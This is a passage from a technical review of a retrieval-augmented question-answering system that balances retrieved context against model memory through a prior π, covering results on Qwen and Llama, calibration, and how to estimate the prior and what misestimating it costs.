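With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG overall but used correct documents far better. It would therefore lead in any collection where at least a quarter of the documents are correct. On altered documents, it gave fewer answers than the plain reader, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (73% versus 89%).

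The Llama result is less encouraging. GenRead, which answers from a passage the model writes itself, scored higher than the system by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of questions. The system beat the plain reader by 11.1 points overall, but only because it answered less often, and the plain reader did better once more than about 40% of the documents were right. This was partly because the system sometimes removed the value the question asked for when it shortened Llama's answers.

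Calibration also failed to transfer. With Llama, the selector gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. Setting the prior π to the true share of unaltered documents reduced the calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31, because changing the prior doesn't correct the selector's errors in weighing evidence from a new kind of document.

The system needs a model that knows something about the subject. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen answered incorrectly from memory 60.5% of the time. The system scored 2.0 at π = 0.25, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader, and raising π to 0.99 increased its score only to 8.8. Writing more notes doesn't necessarily help, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In one case, all six runs named the wrong doctoral adviser for Richard Dawkins.

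### Estimating the prior, and the cost of getting it wrong

Pham Van and Tran suggest setting π to 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. They leave estimating π from unlabelled questions to future work. Estimating it by averaging the selector's probabilities would be risky, because those probabilities were far too high on ClashEval with Llama.

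A more dependable way to estimate the prior odds for conflicts is to check a random sample by hand. Suppose an operator takes 100 conflicts from the system's records, looks up the right answers, and finds that the context is right in 72, memory in 8 and neither in 20. The estimated odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the context, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 1 up to 18 to 1. In the postage example, the best answer changed at 6 to 1, so the operator couldn't tell from this sample which answer to choose. With 1,000 conflicts in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about 7 to 1 and 11 to 1, which is entirely above 6 to 1 and so favours the context.

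The selector's π covers every context that gives an answer, whether or not it conflicts with the model's memory, so the operator would sample from all questions with such contexts. Official price lists and news stories would need separate estimates if one is much more reliable than the other. The operator would also have to repeat the check as the collection changes.

A wrong estimate matters only when it changes the choice. If the evidence favoured memory by 50 to 1, memory would be the better choice whether the prior odds for the context were 4 to 1 or 9 to 1. If the evidence favoured memory by only 6 to 1, confusing those two priors would mean choosing an answer with a 40% chance of being right instead of one with a 60% chance, which would lower the expected score from +0.2 to −0.2.

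We can use Qwen's published scores to roughly estimate the loss in score over a whole collection. The next table shows the system's estimated score on mixtures of clean and wrong-branch contexts at two settings of π.

| Contexts that are right | System set to π = 0.25 | System set to π = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.5 | −29.5 |
| 90% | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| 99% | 63.8 | 71.8 |

Trusting a poor collection too much lowers the score by 59 points, while trusting an excellent one too little lowers it by 8. At 90%, one setting is too high and the other too low, and both score roughly three points below the correct prior. Someone unsure about a collection like this one would do better to set π too low than too high.

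That advice holds only where the model's memory is good and up to date. On GRACE questions about organisations, such as who owns or runs them, the system with Qwen did 16.1 points worse than the plain reader when the context was right, apparently because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead of the context. For prices, laws and clinical guidance, Pham Van and Tran recommend setting π to 0.9 or higher.
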